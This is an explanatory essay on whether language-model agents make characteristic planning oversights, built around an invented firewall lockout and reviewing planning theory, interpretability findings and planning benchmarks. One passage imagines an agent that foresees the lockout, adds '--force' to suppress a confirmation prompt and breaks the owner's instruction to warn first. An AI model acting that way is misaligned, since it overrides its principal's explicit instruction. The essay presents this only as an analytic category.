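# Do language models make characteristic planning oversights? The evidence on long-horizon reasoning

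## What counts as a planning oversight, and as a limit

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run a command on a computer, read the result and choose what to do next. Agents write software, run servers and fill in forms, and some of their failures are planning oversights. A planning oversight is a failure to foresee a consequence or requirement of one's own plan when the available information made it foreseeable. For example, an agent may skip something that a later step needs, take two steps in the wrong order, or destroy a file or connection that it is still using. Even if present models characteristically make such oversights, that would not settle the harder question of whether the oversights reveal a limit in how far models can reason ahead.

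### An agent that locks itself out

In an invented example, a small company runs its web site on a rented Linux server. The owner gives an agent the login details and asks it to tighten the firewall while keeping the web site reachable, then install the pending security updates and restart the web server. A firewall controls which network traffic a machine accepts, based on the traffic's port, a number that identifies the service it is meant for. Web traffic uses ports 80 and 443. The agent works from another machine over SSH, the usual way to control a server remotely, which uses port 22. The agent settles on the following plan after step 2.

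| Step | Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log in over SSH | Port 22 accepts traffic; the login details work | A connection exists |
| 2 | List the services that accept traffic | Connection | The output shows the web server on ports 80 and 443, SSH on port 22 |
| 3 | Add firewall rules allowing ports 80 and 443 | Connection; administrator rights | Two rules are on file; traffic flows as before |
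| 4 | Switch the firewall on | Connection; administrator rights | Ports 80 and 443 stay open; port 22 closes; the connection drops |
| 5 | Install the updates | Connection; administrator rights | Never reached |
| 6 | Restart the web server | Connection; administrator rights | Never reached |

The software does behave like this. According to Debian's *ufw* (2023), the manual page for a common Linux firewall program, the firewall is initially off and refuses incoming traffic by default once enabled, so switching it on may drop existing SSH connections. Allowing port 22 first prevents this. The page also describes two safeguards. Enabling the firewall over SSH brings up a confirmation prompt unless the command includes "--force", and "--dry-run" shows what a command would change without changing it.

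The failure happens at step 4, but the agent could have foreseen it from the end of step 2. By then, it has a record that its connection uses port 22. Its plan sets up a firewall that blocks traffic by default, includes no rule for port 22, and has two later steps that need the connection. Step 3 does no harm, and adding a rule to allow port 22 any time before step 4 would fix the plan. After step 4, the agent can't fix anything because every repair needs the connection it has lost.

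It seems fair to count information as available to the agent if a quick look-up would have shown it. The default setting meets that test even though it never appeared in front of the agent, because one command would have opened the manual that contains it. If the hosting company ran a second firewall that the agent had no means of inspecting, and that firewall cut the connection, there would have been no oversight, even though the owner would see the same dead server.

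### Plans, loops and horizons

The columns of the table come from automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence much older than language models. A precondition is a fact that must hold before an action can succeed. If *s* is the set of facts that hold now, an action *a* can succeed when all of its preconditions are in *s*. Afterwards, the facts are *s*, minus those that *a* makes false, plus those that *a* makes true. A dependency is anything a later step needs to work, such as a file, a permission, a connection, money or an earlier result.

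Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* distinguishes two flaws that a plan can have before anyone carries it out. An "open goal" is a precondition that the planner has not yet decided how to establish. A "threat" is a step that makes a fact false after an earlier step has made it true, when a later step requires it and nothing in between restores it. In the firewall plan, step 1 establishes the connection, step 4 breaks it, and step 5 needs it. Allowing port 22 removes the threat. Moving the updates and the restart ahead of step 4 would let both run, but the owner would still be locked out.

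A conventional planning program routinely checks for such flaws, but a language-model agent doesn't have to. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The model receives a text and returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the surrounding program runs it, appends the output to the text and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. Codex gives the model a tool for writing down a plan, but the loop runs the same way whether the plan is sound, unsound or absent.

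The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes and controls what input it receives at each step. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word in much the same sense. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and observations on one attempt.

Within the loop, a model can choose its next action greedily or with lookahead. A greedy choice takes the action with the highest immediate score, without simulating what follows. For a job that begins "tighten the firewall", "switch the firewall on" scores well. Lookahead means simulating what follows from an action before deciding whether to take it, which here means working out how step 5 would go once step 4 had taken effect. A reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate thought before it answers, has room for lookahead but doesn't necessarily use it.

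The context window is the text a model can attend to at one time. It is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has to hold the model's output as well as its input. Bolin notes that one request may lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the window. Codex therefore replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version once it passes a set length, which is called compaction. Anthropic points out that this is risky because it is hard to tell in advance which tokens later steps will need, and removed text can be recovered only if the harness has stored it elsewhere. An agent that has lost the line "SSH on port 22" before step 4 would have to recover it before taking it into account, unlike an agent that still has it.

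Horizon means the length of a task, and there are two common ways to measure it. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) count necessary actions, the fewest an optimal agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. By this measure, a simple task is still short even if an agent takes fifty actions on it.

The other count is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation organisation METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is defined the same way. These horizons measure how hard a task is rather than how long the agent runs,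 which is usually much less. The experts start each task with little context, as a new employee would. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. As of May 2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

The firewall job is short by either measure, since it needs a handful of actions and would take an experienced administrator a few minutes, not counting updates. So an oversight, even a disastrous one, is not in itself evidence about long-horizon reasoning.

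### Other ways to close port 22

The owner of the dead server knows only that port 22 is closed. An oversight may be the cause, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

An agent may fail because it carried out a good plan incorrectly. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason calls an error a slip or a lapse when the actions did not go as planned, and a mistake when they went as planned but missed the goal because the plan was wrong. An agent that meant to allow port 22 and typed 222 has made a slip, and its trajectory would show the right intention followed by the wrong command. Planning oversights are mistakes in Reason's sense, but not every mistake is a planning oversight, since a plan can also rest on a falsehood that the planner had no way to check.

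The agent may also have had the fact and lost it. Suppose that three hundred tool calls separate step 2 from step 4 and that compaction has dropped the list of ports. Wang and colleagues class this as memory limitation. The failure is one of memory because the list is no longer available, although this is a weaker excuse if the agent could have quickly listed the ports again. They use a separate label, "catastrophic forgetting", for information that is still in the context window but no longer affects what the model does. A plan that ignores a dependency recorded there does fit the definition of an oversight, and forgetting may be the cause. Repeating the fact just before step 4 is a simple way to find out.

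A third possible cause is a misread instruction. The agent takes "keep the web site reachable" to mean "keep nothing but the web site reachable" and shuts port 22 on purpose. It is wrong about what the owner wanted, but its plan could still serve the mistaken goal well. Here the plan doesn't, because the updates still come after the lockout, so the agent has also overlooked a dependency.

Last, the agent may have foreseen the problem. HSE, the British regulator of workplace safety, separates errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure, usually well-meant attempts to get the job done. Suppose the owner had asked for a warning before any change that might interrupt access. The agent writes in its reasoning that the connection may drop, adds "--force" to suppress the prompt, and goes ahead. This is a violation rather than an error, because the agent foresaw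 the problem and knowingly broke an instruction. The evidence for that is the agent's earlier reasoning and not the option alone, since automated scripts often include "--force" when no one is there to answer a prompt.

These histories can overlap. HSE cautions that an error may not fit a single category, and Wang and colleagues allow several labels for one failed run, so that a planning error can stem from forgetting. On Reason's account, even a plain omission is ambiguous, because the person may have missed the step when forming the plan, holding the intention in memory, carrying it out, or checking afterwards. Anyone who counts planning oversights from outcomes alone will therefore count too many. Counting them from a full trajectory still requires judgement, because a model's written reasoning may omit what drove the choice.

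### When an oversight is characteristic

Agents in real deployments have cut off things they needed, but an incident shows only that the failure can happen. Calling it characteristic of language models is a stronger claim, which we can assess with four tests: whether the oversight recurs across models, whether it is more common than random slips would explain, whether it differs from what skilled people do, and whether it persists with better models and tooling.

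If models from different developers make the same oversight, a quirk of one developer's training can't explain it. The cause could still be something their training has in common, since developers use overlapping text and similar methods, or it may lie in the task. James Reason describes "error traps", situations that keep drawing different people into the same error. A firewall that blocks traffic by default and is administered over a connection it filters looks very much like one.

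Comparing planning oversights with random slips requires a baseline. In an invented example, a correct firewall plan has three rules, for ports 22, 80 and 443, and an agent leaves out exactly one of them in each of ninety failed runs. If the omissions were random, about thirty runs would lack the rule for port 22. If seventy-five runs lacked it, an obvious explanation would be that the instruction mentions the web site, but the agent has to infer the need for SSH. Poor foresight would concentrate errors on unstated dependencies in this way. A falling success rate on longer tasks is much weaker evidence of poor foresight, because small independent slips accumulate with length and would lower the rate anyway.

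Human error is not random either, so deciding whether an oversight is characteristic of models depends heavily on comparing them with skilled people. That comparison is awkward in the firewall case because skilled people make the same error. *iptables-apply* (Krafft and GW) documents a script, first written in 2006, that guards against it by applying new firewall rules and then asking the administrator to confirm them. If the rules have cut the administrator's own connection, no confirmation can arrive, and the script restores the old rules after ten seconds. The script's existence doesn't show how often people make the error, and models might still make it ten times as often, or a tenth as often.

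Rates of oversight in people and models can be compared fairly only if both work under the same conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss a grammar test in which people outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. The models did as well as people or better once their prompts included a few worked examples. For the firewall, a fair comparison would give people and models the same manual, access and chance to try a dry run.

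Survival is the test that older findings are most likely to fail. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, wrapped up tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, so engineers added resets to the harness to compensate. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, no longer did this, and the resets became unnecessary. It would have been a mistake to call the behaviour characteristic of language models when it described only one. The effects of tooling need more careful interpretation, because tooling can hide an oversight without preventing it. A script like Krafft's keeps the server reachable, but the agent has still sent the command that would have made it unreachable. Attempts are therefore a better measure than outages, which would understate how often the agent makes the mistake.

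### From a characteristic oversight to a limit

An oversight could pass all four tests and still reveal no limit in reasoning. Psychologists distinguish competence from performance, and Millière and Rathkopf adapt this distinction to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material but fails an exam from nerves has competence despite the poor performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the point to models, arguing that neither failing nor passing a test proves whether a model has a capacity.

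Millière and Rathkopf list three kinds of obstacle that can mask a model's capacity: test demands unrelated to the ability in question, too little computation at the moment of answering, and interference from another process inside the network. For planning, this means that a failure points to a limit only if it persists when the model has the information, memory and time it needs. To test whether a model can foresee the firewall lockout, an experimenter would put the list of ports and the relevant defaults in the context window, keep the record short enough that compaction never starts, and let a reasoning model think at length before each command. If the agent still shut port 22, the experimenter could ask it what the command would do to its own connection. A correct answer would mean that the model can trace the consequence but fails to do so unprompted while it works. That would be a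 serious defect in an agent, and the owner's server would still be unreachable, but it would not be an inability to reason ahead.

The opposite danger is that someone determined to defend the model can always propose one more kind of help, so that no failure counts against it. The help therefore can't include the conclusion the model is supposed to reach. For example, an evaluator can tell the agent that SSH uses port 22, but warning it not to lock itself out would do the planning for it. The time allowed also has to be stated, because a model that can't solve a problem in one minute of thinking may solve it in ten.

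Successes need the same scrutiny as failures, because an agent might add a firewall rule for port 22 every time simply because administrators' scripts usually contain one. If SSH were moved to port 2222, an agent that traces its own dependencies would change the rule to match, while one that repeats a formula would not. Millière and Rathkopf emphasize how general a strategy is and do not require it to resemble a human one.

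A failure shows a limit on long-horizon reasoning only if it is caused by the number of actions between a fact and its use. The agent would have to handle a dependency reliably when it needs the fact three actions later, but be prone to missing the same dependency when it needs the fact three hundred actions later, even with the fact still in its context and each step within its ability.

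## Theory: does step-by-step generation rule out looking ahead?

A language model writes one token at a time, and an agent takes one action at a time. If choosing step by step made it impossible to take later steps into account, planning oversights would follow from the way models work, and no amount of memory or thinking time would remove them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) come close to this position in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (not to be confused with *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, whose first author is also named Wang). They argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy, one that always takes the highest-scoring next step, that greedy policies break down over long horizons, and that planning therefore needs a separate mechanism for simulating futures. Their mathematics holds, but whether it applies to language models depends on whether the models' scores already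 reflect the later consequences of each step.

### The greedy model of reasoning

Wang and colleagues model an agent's environment as a set of states, a set of actions and a deterministic function *T*, where *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows action *a* in state *s*. Each step earns a reward, which may be zero, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards over *H* steps. The agent has a score *û*(*s*, *a*) for each available action, such as how plausible the action looks as a next step. A greedy policy picks the action with the highest score.

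Suppose in some state the agent scores action *a* above action *b*. Then, by Proposition 3.1, for any horizon *H* of at least two steps and any number *M*, there is an environment in which the greedy policy earns 0 and the best policy earns at least *M*. The proof constructs an environment with a single decision point. A simplified version of the firewall job has the same structure. The agent makes one choice, then tries to install the updates, and earns 100 if its connection still exists.

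| First action | Score *û* | Reward now | Reward at the next step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: switch the firewall on | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b*: allow port 22 | 0.6 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The greedy policy takes *a* because 0.9 is more than 0.6, and it ends with nothing. Raising the prize from 100 to a million makes the loss larger but doesn't change the choice, since the scores don't depend on the prize.

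Beam search, which keeps several partial plans and ranks them by their accumulated scores, does not solve this problem in general, as Proposition 3.2 shows. Suppose the beam keeps two partial plans, and three actions score 1 each: switching the firewall on, stopping the SSH service and disabling the network card. Allowing port 22 scores 0. Before any reward has appeared, the beam fills up with two of the three actions that cut the connection and drops the only plan that works. The proof uses *B* + 1 such decoys for a beam of width *B*, so the same failure can be constructed for a wider beam by adding more decoys.

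Lookahead solves the example. A policy that simulates each action and the step after it computes a value of 0 + 0 for *a* and 0 + 100 for *b*, so it takes *b*. Proposition 3.3 generalises this result to show that in some environments, every policy that relies on step-wise scores alone earns no reward, while a policy with one step of lookahead earns the maximum.

One step is enough only because the trap shows itself one step later. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues prove that lookahead of any fixed depth *k* has the same weakness when the rewards lie just beyond its reach. They string together a series of forks. At each one, both branches pay nothing for *k* steps, and the good branch pays a reward *r* at step *k* + 1. The policy sees a tie, falls back on its scores and takes the decoy every time. Its shortfall against the best policy is at least

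*r* × ⌊(*H* − 1) / (*k* + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Over 13 steps, a policy that looks 2 steps ahead can miss four rewards, and one that looks 5 steps ahead can miss two. (The appendix counts the action under evaluation as the first of the *k* steps, whereas the proof of Proposition 3.3 starts counting after it. "One-step" lookahead in the proposition is therefore depth 2 in the appendix, where depth 1 would see only the two zeros in the "reward now" column.)

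### Scores that already contain the future

The proof of Proposition 3.1 takes the scores as given and then constructs an environment in which following them leads to a bad result. An administrator who had to rank the two commands before learning anything about the server, and couldn't revise the ranking afterwards, could be made to fail in the same way. The lookahead policy can consult the true transition function and the true rewards, so the difference between the two policies is partly one of information and only partly one of method.

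Now let the scores depend on the environment. Write *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the total reward from taking *a* in *s* and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = reward of this step + the highest *Q* available in the next state.

In the firewall example, *Q* is 0 for switching the firewall on and 100 for allowing port 22. A greedy policy that uses *Q* as its score takes the right action without simulating anything. This holds at every horizon because *Q* already accounts for what happens later. The scores don't have to be accurate, as long as the best action scores highest. The greedy agent would also keep its connection if switching the firewall on scored 0.5 and allowing port 22 scored 0.6.

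Wang and colleagues say they don't assume that the scores encode future return, which is legitimate for a worst-case theorem. But their conclusion about language models also requires that the models' scores actually leave out the future, and no theorem about arbitrary scores can establish that. They accept that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its own attempts, embeds long-horizon decisions in the model's parameters. They object that such a model can't revise an early commitment while it is running.

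There are mathematical reasons to expect that next-token scores can carry such information. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the complete plan "allow port 22, then install the updates", 0.1 to another plan that starts by allowing port 22, and 0.2 in total to plans that start by switching the firewall on. The probability of a first step is the sum over all the plans that begin with it, so the model must give "allow port 22" a probability of 0.8. A model that prefers good complete plans will therefore prefer good first steps, if its probabilities are consistent. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) makes this connection exact by proving a one-to-one correspondence between models that generate token by token and models that score whole sequences. It identifies the correspondence as a special case of the "soft Bellman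 equation", a version of the recursion for *Q* with a smoothed maximum.

An earlier result goes further. According to *From r to Q* (2024), a language model's token scores are always the optimal soft *Q*-function for some reward function. This holds even for a model that shuts port 22 at every opportunity, because its scores are optimal for a reward function that rewards shutting port 22. The result answers the objection that token scores cannot represent long-run values, but leaves open whether a particular model's scores represent the values its user cares about.

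Training may also not find such scores, even though they exist. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues argue that ordinary generation forces a model to commit to one token at every step, which prevents it from exploring several continuations, and gives easy and hard tokens the same amount of computation. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) discuss a related weakness in training. A model learning from existing text always sees the correct preceding words, even where it would have chosen wrong ones, so those words lead up to a later word even if the model failed to prepare for it. They suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own earlier choices.

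### Myopic traps in a knowledge graph

Whether real scores reflect later steps is therefore an empirical question, and Wang and colleagues tested it. Their agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by named relations. To find where a film's director studied, for example, an agent has to go from the film to its director and then to a university. A relation from the film to the city where it was shot might look relevant but not lead to the answer.

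The experiment used several collections of such questions. Those in WebQSP mostly need one or two moves, and those in ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) typically need two to four. For each question, the researchers supplied a part of the graph that always contained a route to the answer, so missing data couldn't explain a failure. The default model was LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. The researchers compared greedy selection, a beam of width eight, and a lookahead policy that simulated two moves.

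They defined a myopic trap as a first move that ranks among the best by its local score but leads to a much worse position than another available move. For example, the agent may no longer be able to reach the answer, or may need a far longer route.

| Strategy | First move into a trap, CWQ | First move into a trap, WebQSP | Recovery after first error, CWQ | Recovery after first error, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
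| Greedy, single step | 56.3% | 51.8% | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Beam search | 72.4% | 69.9% | 11.1% | 12.9% |
| Lookahead | 24.7% | 18.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |

The greedy agent fell into a trap more than half the time and almost never recovered from its first error. Beam search fell into traps even more often. When the researchers forced a correct first move, the strategies performed equally well, but every strategy failed when the forced move was a trap. The researchers give no figures for this test.

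The first half of that test is informative because it shows that the strategies already differ at the first step. The second half is partly true by definition, since no strategy can reach an answer that the trap has cut off. It is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. On WebQSP, the greedy strategy with LLaMA 3.1 8B answered 73.8% of questions correctly in one agent framework and 79.8% in another. If it had entered a trap on 51.8% of all questions and never recovered, its accuracy couldn't have exceeded 48.2%. Presumably the trap rates cover only the questions for which the researchers could construct a trap.

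A more basic problem is that the researchers programmed the single-step agent to be greedy. At every state it took the action with the highest local score, which is exactly the policy in the theorem. The experiment therefore shows that the local scores in this set-up were poor predictors of later outcomes on questions where a bad move had a high score. It doesn't show how the same model would have chosen if it had been free to reason about where each move led.

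Reducing traps didn't always improve accuracy much. On CWQ, lookahead cut beam search's trap rate by about two thirds, but with LLaMA 3.1 8B it raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points in one framework and 5.0 in the other. The comparison also included LLaMA 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Under the greedy strategy, GPT-4o scored 58.2% on CWQ in the first framework, compared with 46.9% for LLaMA 3.1 8B, so the quality of the local scores makes some difference.

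Another comparison in the same paper counts against its thesis. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent that Wang and colleagues prompted to alternate between reasoning and acting succeeded on 61.3% of tasks. Their search-based method, FLARE, reached 77.8%, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without a search program. With 200 tasks per method, the gap between the last two is less than one task. Wang and colleagues credit the trained policy with "partial" lookahead, and so concede that a model can learn some of the missing mechanism through training and use it while generating text step by step.

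### Words that a model prepares in advance

Interpretability researchers can test more directly whether a model's internal state contains information about text it has yet to generate. They look at activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to each token, and try to identify patterns, called features, that stand for particular concepts. They can then suppress or strengthen a feature and see how the output changes.

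In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, as it wrote rhyming poetry. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme, it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, whereas a model that only improvised would look for a rhyme when it reached the end. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line as well as the last word, so that the line led up to "habit". The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the model wrote a line that ended in the injected word.

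This is a clear counterexample to the view that a next-token predictor can't prepare for what comes later. It is less clear how common this preparation is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, and the model may not always plan. They describe their examples as success cases and estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

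Later studies have tightened the definition of a plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it internally represents a future token early and that representation influences the tokens leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen split this into two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words before it so that they fit. They note that a later word can be predictable from the activations without any planning, as when a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6. The firewall agent's failure is closer to a lack of backward planning, because its later need for the connection should have changed an earlier command.

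Hanna and Ameisen tested both conditions on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue a sentence about someone who handles financial records, where "an" is right only if the next word will be "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and suppressing its features for the planned word made it less accurate on those cases. The models found rhyming harder. By altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen could switch the larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. They conclude that even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

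Other studies disagree about where, and whether, this preparation happens. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report evidence of implicit planning in rhymes and question answering across 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, are more sceptical. They studied three model families, up to Llama-3.1-70B, and could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest model of each family. When they replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the replacement had almost no effect on any other model. Those models held information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it there, and instead drew on the first line's last word to produce the rhyme.

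The same study also tested ordinary prose, which is a better guide to most of what an agent writes. By eight tokens ahead, a linear readout of the activations predicted the token no better than word frequencies did. This suggests that models prepare specific words mainly when the task demands it, though they may still form vaguer plans, such as a representation of what a paragraph is about. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also reports that the planning horizon is short when a model generates strings from a formal grammar and longer when it has to find a path. On short paths, a model trained on next-token prediction held 7.6 times as much information about a correct route it didn't take as about an irrelevant one, and was right 92% of the time. On long paths, the ratio fell to 1.45 and accuracy to 60%. A model trained to predict several tokens at once still had 85% accuracy on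 the long paths, which fits the suspicion that the training objective is part of the problem.

So the scores of at least some models contain information about the future, and the assumption needed to apply the theorem to language models does not hold for every model. But the experiments show this only over short distances. A line of verse is about eight tokens long, while a step in an agent's task may depend on another step thousands of tokens away, and none of these experiments involved an agent.

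### Lookahead in written reasoning

A reasoning model can also write out the consequences of each option before choosing one. It still generates this text one token at a time, but the process as a whole may be a search through possible futures, and nothing in the propositions rules that out.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, looked for such searches in four-in-a-row, a board game, played on a four-by-nine grid. They held a tournament among 27 models and collected 9,696 records of reasoning about a move from the 14 models whose full written reasoning was available. They used GPT-5 to turn each record into a tree of the moves and replies the model had considered. The models did look ahead in writing, and those that built larger trees won more. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, built larger trees and won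 more games at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, with nothing else about the model changed.

The extra wins came from considering more candidate moves. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for this breadth, search depth did not improve predictions of a model's win rate. They then tried to predict each chosen move from the tree, using a formula that rates a position by features such as unblocked rows of two or three pieces. One version applied the formula at the ends of the tree and worked backwards, assuming best play by both sides. A "myopic" version rated only the position right after the model's own move. The myopic version predicted better for every model they fitted. When only one version was right, it was the myopic one in 1,236 cases and the full-tree one in 512. Deleting paragraphs from the models' reasoning also showed that the choice of move depended mostly on the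 shallow parts.

This is better evidence for Wang and colleagues' description than their own experiment is, because here nobody forced the models to be greedy. An agent that behaved this way on the server might write down that turning on the firewall will close port 22, and then turn it on anyway. It would have foreseen the consequence without acting on it, which needs a different fix from failing to foresee it.

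There are reasons to be cautious about this result. An unblocked row of three is valuable only because it can become a row of four, so even the myopic formula involves a little looking ahead. Working backwards through a tree can also lead to bad moves if the tree omits the opponent's best reply, so a player with an incomplete tree may be right to discount it. The comparison with people is also loose. The models' written searches reached an average maximum depth of 1.8 moves, counting both sides' moves, against 4 to 6 for human players. But Chen and colleagues counted only what the language models wrote down, while earlier researchers inferred the human figure by fitting a model to people's choices. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also played in the tournament, but their developers release only summaries of their reasoning, so the finding doesn't cover them or the stronger models released since.

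## Formal planning puzzles with checkable answers

When a task is described exactly, a program can check whether a plan works. Much of the early evidence that language models couldn't plan came from tests of this kind. The strongest models now match specialised planning programs on a difficult set of these tests, so it is now more useful to ask which tasks they still fail and why.

### How a program checks a plan

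Researchers usually write these tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file defines the kinds of facts that can hold and the available actions, with their preconditions and effects. A task file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. In Blocksworld, the best-known domain, a hand moves blocks one at a time, and it can move only a "clear" block, meaning one with nothing on top. This action takes block *x* off block *y*:

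```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) includes a small task as a worked example in the prompt given to the models. Block b1 sits on b4, b4 sits on b2, and b3 stands alone. The goal is to have b4 on b3 and b2 on b1, which can be reached in six actions.

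| Step | Action | Preconditions | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack b1 from b4 | b1 on b4; b1 clear; hand empty | b1 in hand; b4 on b2; b3 |
| 2 | Put b1 on the table | b1 in hand | b1; b4 on b2; b3 |
| 3 | Unstack b4 from b2 | b4 on b2; b4 clear; hand empty | b4 in hand; b1; b2; b3 |
| 4 | Stack b4 on b3 | b4 in hand; b3 clear | b4 on b3; b1; b2 |
| 5 | Pick up b2 | b2 on table; b2 clear; hand empty | b2 in hand; b4 on b3; b1 |
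| 6 | Stack b2 on b1 | b2 in hand; b1 clear | b2 on b1; b4 on b3 |

A validator such as VAL, which many of these studies use, starts from the initial facts and checks each step's preconditions before applying its effects. At the end, it checks the goal. Suppose a model stacks b4 on b1 at step 4. The move is legal, but the validator rejects step 6 because that step needs b1 to be clear. In Nau's terms, the new step 4 is a threat to step 6. The validator finds the step where the plan fails, which may come well after the step where the planner overlooked something.

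Blocksworld is decades old, and a model has probably read many solved examples. Even in a new task, words like "unstack" and "table" hint at what to do. To remove these hints, researchers replace the names with random strings, using the same string for the same name throughout. The facts, actions and shortest plans stay the same, so a planning program is unaffected. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) measured the effect on Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024. The model solved 67.5% of 40 Blocksworld tasks with the ordinary names and 40.0% of the same tasks once every predicate and action had a meaningless name. With so few tasks, the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Part of it may also come from copying errors rather than planning errors, because a plan with a miscopied string fails the check too.

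### The "can't plan" debate

PlanBench, a set of tests that Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues published in 2023, made Blocksworld and its disguised version the standard planning tests for language models. Early models did badly, especially on the disguised version. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models were doing approximate retrieval, meaning that they produced text resembling plans they had seen without working out what each action would change. In a 2024 position paper whose title begins "LLMs can't plan", Kambhampati and colleagues went further and argued that a model could not reliably produce correct plans by itself, though it could propose ideas to a sound planning or checking program.

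OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, complicated this position in September 2024. It solved 97.8% of PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks and 52.8% of the disguised ones, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). Most earlier models had solved none of the disguised tasks when given no examples (*Planning in Strawberry Fields*, 2024). Retrieval by familiar words doesn't easily explain o1-preview's success on half of the disguised tasks, but a planner that used only the stated rules would have scored the same on both versions. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* describes o1 as a move from approximate retrieval to "approximate reasoning".

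### Models against planning programs

The PlanBench tasks were small, with at most five blocks and shortest plans of no more than 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The 2026 version of their paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released that year. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so no model could have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist of common errors. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan.

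The researchers compared the language models with LAMA, a common baseline planner, and with DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two winners of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu, 227 for DecStar and 204 for LAMA. GPT-5, from August 2025, solved 205. After the researchers replaced all names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152.

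| Domain (45 tasks each) | Best of the three planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 31 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: paint a floor with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: collect samples and images | 34 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
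| Sokoban: push boxes to goals | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
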